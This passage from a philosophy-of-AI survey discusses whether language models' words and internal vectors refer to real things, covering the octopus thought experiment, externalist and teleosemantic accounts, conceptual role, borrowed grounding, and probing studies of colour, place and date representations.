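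Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. An islander's message about coconuts refers to coconuts. The octopus has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal with them, so intuitively its own messages do not refer to anything.

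Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when asked questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière drop the prediction and assume the octopus replies perfectly. The argument then rests on an intuition about where meaning comes from rather than on what the octopus can do, so no test of its answers could refute it. Williams adds that the intuition is strongest if causal or informational connections are the only possible source of content.

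Part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière find five uses of it, which differ in what they connect a word such as "dog" to:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | An interpretation that two speakers have worked out together |
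| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

Only referential grounding connects a vector to something in the world, such as a dog. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding but considers the problem unsolved.

### Reference inherited from speakers

People often refer to things they have never encountered and know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants that happened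 to trace the same sentence in sand would not refer to anyone, because they lack that connection.

Their argument comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Hilary Putnam's best-known case for it is Twin Earth, a planet where the stuff people call "water" looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet the word refers to a different substance on each planet. The community with the late calendar is a variant of this case. Speakers can also rely on experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm".

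According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the strings that language models receive have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories. It is therefore a mistake, they argue, to say that models receive only strings of symbols. If a model belongs to our linguistic community, its word "Monday" refers to Monday. If the same model were trained in the other community, its "Monday" would refer to our Tuesday. The model's community would thus settle which of the seven assignments is right.

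Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that models belong to the community. Members may have to draw certain inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but models are well placed to learn connections between words. It is less clear whether members also need intentions. A plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use words as the community does, which even small children have. The requirement can't be an intention to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can intend to use words as the community does.

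They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only contact with the world. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would presumably say that his words refer. But Izzy is a human being with wants and plans, so this reaction may depend on traits that he shares with us but not with a language model.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think intentions are necessary. Suppose Sita thinks she sees a flying mammal in the window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is actually a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone can hear the name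 "Napoleon" and give it to a pet aardvark. So the history of a name is not enough to determine what a speaker refers to with it, because the speaker must also intend to use it as others do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack such intentions because training gives them only correlations among tokens. The same kind of network could process amino acids or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors would identify which. An externalist can reply that Luke doesn't know the history of "Peano" either. They also say that a model uses the same vector for "bat" whichever kind of bat is involved. The embedding table does have a fixed row for "bat", but attention changes the later states, as it does for "bank" near "pond". A state that distinguishes the two kinds of bat contains information that they say is missing, though it is not yet an intention.

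Even if a model's words inherit their reference, its vectors do not automatically inherit it too. A photocopy of the word "Monday" refers to Monday, but nothing inside the photocopier represents a day.

### Information with a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account applies directly to internal states. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions, drawn from teleosemantics, for a state to represent a thing in the world. The state must carry information about the thing through suitable causal links, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

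The causal links can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still have thoughts about it because they learned of it from others. A model trained on text by people who live in the world adds one more link to this causal chain. Williams sees a difficulty here, because people often write about things that are absent, past, future or fictional, so the appearance of a word is poor evidence that the thing it refers to is nearby.

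Like Williams, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training with human feedback to provide selection. Suppose the raters ask which day of the week 4 July 2025 was and reward "Friday". If a state helps the model give this answer, training preserves the state because it carries information about the calendar. Raters in the other community would reward the same word, but they would mean the day we call Saturday. The two models therefore have different histories of selection even though their vectors are identical.

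The objection that raters can reward only what they believe is weaker for weekdays than for obscure facts, because people rarely stay wrong about what day it is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière more tentatively extend the account to models without such feedback. A prompt with several worked examples can set a standard of truth for the answer that follows, although the model doesn't retain what it learns from the prompt. Prediction alone may also be enough in a board game, where keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict the next move.

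Two readers objected when Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised the paper on the Brains Blog. Wolfgang Stegemann argued that causes and selection can establish only a correlation, and that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller until it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer Stegemann, since they claim only that some states have content, not that the system understands anything. Kryszak's example is harder to dismiss, because they would probably have to accept that some of a controller's states represent temperature, or explain why a language model's training is different.

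### Meaning without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models can capture important aspects of meaning without any direct connection to the world. They rely on conceptual role, so the vector for "Monday" would mean what it does because the model relates it in the right ways to "Tuesday", "weekend" and "back to work".

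The view works best for words such as "and". Someone who draws the right inferences with "and" knows its whole meaning, and the word has no object to refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's states for such words may be as meaningful as they could be.

"Monday" is different, because its role is the same in both communities. A defender of conceptual role can consistently say that the two words have the same meaning but pick out different days, though this makes reference something beyond the vector's meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that indefinitely many networks of roles are coherent. Something has to explain why people and models have one that fits the actual world, and they think the explanation must include contact with that world.

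### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On one, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person writes a prompt, the model produces tokens, and the person interprets those. For a question h, this gives two sets of claims, and the model's answer is sound if

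P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every claim in the model's answer is among those that a suitably idealised person could draw from the texts. A chatbot for the airline Air Canada failed this test when it described a refund policy that the company did not have. A correct answer can fail too. If the support chatbot of the payments company Klarna explains how to write computer code, its answer counts as unsound because the company's own texts do not cover the subject.

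People also have a third route, direct experience of the world, which the model lacks. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. In their view, the reader supplies the meaning of the model's answer, and false answers are an inevitable result of the model's missing connection to the world.

The last step doesn't follow from their definition. Soundness measures agreement with reliable texts. Someone with plenty of experience of the world can still contradict those texts, and a printed table of capital cities can agree with them completely. Whether a model makes errors is therefore not evidence of whether it has any grounding.

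Floridi and colleagues mainly argue that inheriting the structure people have given to language is different from being able to ground anything oneself, and that a model only does the first. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer with the example of uranium, which a person can learn about from a book. Floridi and colleagues can reply that this person has a great deal of direct contact with other things and can be asked to justify what they say. On the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on other people's contact with the world.

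The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts, including that a text-trained model is connected to Monday only through people who use the word. They disagree about whether a connection that others established can give the vector content of its own, or the content belongs only to the people who write and read the text.

### Colours, places and dates

Experiments can show how much of the world's structure a model picks up from text, although they cannot settle that dispute. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested colour words in three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They gave the models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive, and recorded the resulting states. They compared the similarities among these states with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a three-coordinate system designed so that distance reflects how different two colours look to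 people. Williams reports that two methods of analysis found the modest match mentioned earlier.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 some colour words with their RGB codes, such as red with (255, 0, 0), and asked for the codes of other colours. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, GPT-3 did well. The examples in the prompt connected a few words to colours, and the structure the model had learned from text let it work out others. For the days of the week, someone or something would still have to match one point to its day, but the direction of "one day later" would then determine the other six.

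The best-known study of places and dates is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024) by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. They ran Llama-2 models on the names of places, people and works, and took the state at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these states to predict where each place is, or when each person lived or work appeared. The data included 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. They scored the probes by R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For places around the world, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 on names left out of the probes' training. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models had learned coherent representations of the real world and not just superficial statistics.

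Barenholtz (2026) repeated the test in *World Properties without World Models*, using fixed word vectors from older systems such as word2vec. These vectors record which words occur near each other. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, and for the same places and people, the averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2 did considerably better, but most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, every method ordered the items poorly, although a map or timeline should provide that finer order.

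Much of the remaining gap came from working out which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which separate people who share a name. These vectors matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death, without processing the name. This comparison covers only the 89 percent of places and 63 percent of people that had article vectors.

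The spelling of a place name can hint at where the place is, as the endings "-ville" and "-grad" do. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result spelling could explain. For places in the world and in the United States, spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the raw R². The probes still recovered 63 to 77 percent of the headroom, which is the improvement that remains possible beyond spelling. If spelling alone scored 0.50 and the probe scored 0.85 out of a possible 1, the probe would recover 0.35 of the remaining 0.50, or 70 percent.

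The results for New York City were much weaker, and *How High Is 0.6?* could not separate them from the effect of clues in the names. In the original study, probes tested on a borough left out of their training did only slightly better than chance. The larger model's probes for dates recovered 58 percent of the headroom for historical figures and 54 percent for news headlines, while the smaller model's recovered 46 and 21 percent.

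*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found similar traces of dates and places in two other models, both designed to turn whole texts into vectors. Longitude seemed to have a nonlinear form, perhaps because it wraps around the globe. A point at 179 degrees east is close to one at 179 degrees west, but a linear scale puts them at opposite ends.

### Coincidence or the structure of text

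Williams points out that such matches could also be coincidences, or could arise because the vectors match the structure of text, which resembles the structure of the world. Coincidence is hard to believe when a probe succeeds on thousands of names it was not trained on. Barenholtz's results make the second explanation much more plausible for places and dates, since word associations alone contain much of the information, but they do not establish that Llama-2 uses only those associations.

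Karkada and colleagues explain why text has this structure. Names of nearby places tend to occur together more often, as do names of neighbouring months. When this is the main pattern in the data, the vectors for places form a curved sheet that resembles a map, and linear probes can easily read coordinates from it. Williams can use this finding as a description of a rival structure that the model might be exploiting, while Coelho Mollo and Millière can count the effect of distance on what people write as part of the causal link between vectors and places.

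According to Williams, a state would have content about the world if the model exploited the state's match with the world. Even a model trained only to predict text could do this, for example by using a record of countries' actual capitals to predict what a writer will say.

Williams proposes a test that improves the match with the world and the match with word counts separately, to see which helps performance more. The test needs a measure of performance that suits the model's training. This would be giving high probability to the words people actually write for a model trained only on prediction, and giving true answers for one trained on human feedback about truthfulness.

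By this standard, the intervention study by Chen and colleagues used the wrong measure. Its two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, had been trained only to predict text, but the researchers scored them on whether they named the correct country. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, also combined probes with interventions, using invented descriptions of where objects are. They report that models encode the positions linearly and use them. Because the scenes are invented, the model cannot have memorised where the objects are. But the scenes exist only in the text, so the experiment tests whether a model represents a described situation, not whether it is connected to real objects.

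Weekdays would be a difficult case for Williams's test because the calendar and the text have nearly the same structure, though they might differ in spacing. The calendar has every day one step from the next, but if "Saturday" and "Sunday" occur together unusually often, the word counts would put them closer together than other neighbouring days. A researcher could therefore check whether an evenly or unevenly spaced circle fits the vectors better. If the even circle did, all seven shifts would still match the calendar equally well. The test can favour days over word counts, but only the history of the words or of the model's training can determine which vector represents which day.

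### Images, tools and actions

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that processing images, as many current models do, is not enough to ground a model, though people often assume it is. Their example is CLIP, which has one network for images and one for captions, trained to give matching pairs similar vectors. CLIP connects "dog" with pictures of dogs, but they see nothing in its training that gives it the function of getting facts about the world right. This is open to question, since a caption usually matches a picture because it correctly describes what is in it.

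One thought experiment separates rich data from contact with the world. An implant records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would have far more information about the world than a text model does, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with things. Even these recordings might add little about weekdays, because a Monday looks much like a Tuesday unless a calendar or newspaper is in view.

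Floridi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about images for a different reason. They discuss an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which a model predicted a word more easily when given a matching scene. Disabling the attention heads that carried information from the scene removed part of this benefit. Floridi and colleagues accept that the link is real, but regard it as a link between words and image files, both of which people have made.

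A tool can make more of a difference in the weekday example. Suppose a model can call a program that returns the current day. "Monday" now enters the model's input because it is Monday, and the model can be right or wrong about today. But people chose the word the program returns, and a clock in the other community would return "Monday" on our Tuesday. Floridi and colleagues treat a tool's output as more text for someone to interpret.

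On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, it would matter whether the model's training depended on what day it actually was. Suppose a model arranges deliveries and training rewards it when the parcel arrives while the customer is at home, and the customer is at home only on Mondays. A state that helps the model succeed would then be selected for its connection with Monday, even if nobody ever rated the truth of a sentence about Monday.

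The same distinction applies to robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carries them out. The language model's training never took account of whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's vectors refer to. They contrast this with an experiment in which Felix Hill and colleagues (2020) showed a program an unfamiliar object in a virtual room, with the sentence "This is a dax". Training then rewarded the program for picking up the dax after the objects had moved. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the program's states refer to objects in that room. Some recent robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, also learn from images, language and movements together, so training can preserve states that help them act successfully.

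Floridi and colleagues are not persuaded by robots either, because a robot processes sensor data without experiencing anything. Kryszak's comment raises a difficulty for this reply, since the brain also works with electrical potentials and chemicals, and how those acquire meaning needs explaining too. If the answer is experience, giving a system cameras and motors cannot resolve the disagreement, because the two sides could agree on everything a robot detects and does.

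Systems that combine a model with tools and a memory also make it harder to say what does the representing. In the delivery example, it might be a vector in the model, a line in a stored list of appointments, or both together. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts may get their content from different histories. They also say the contents may not match human concepts. For example, training on deliveries might preserve a state that means "days when this customer answers the door" rather than "Monday", even if the two coincide until the customer changes jobs.
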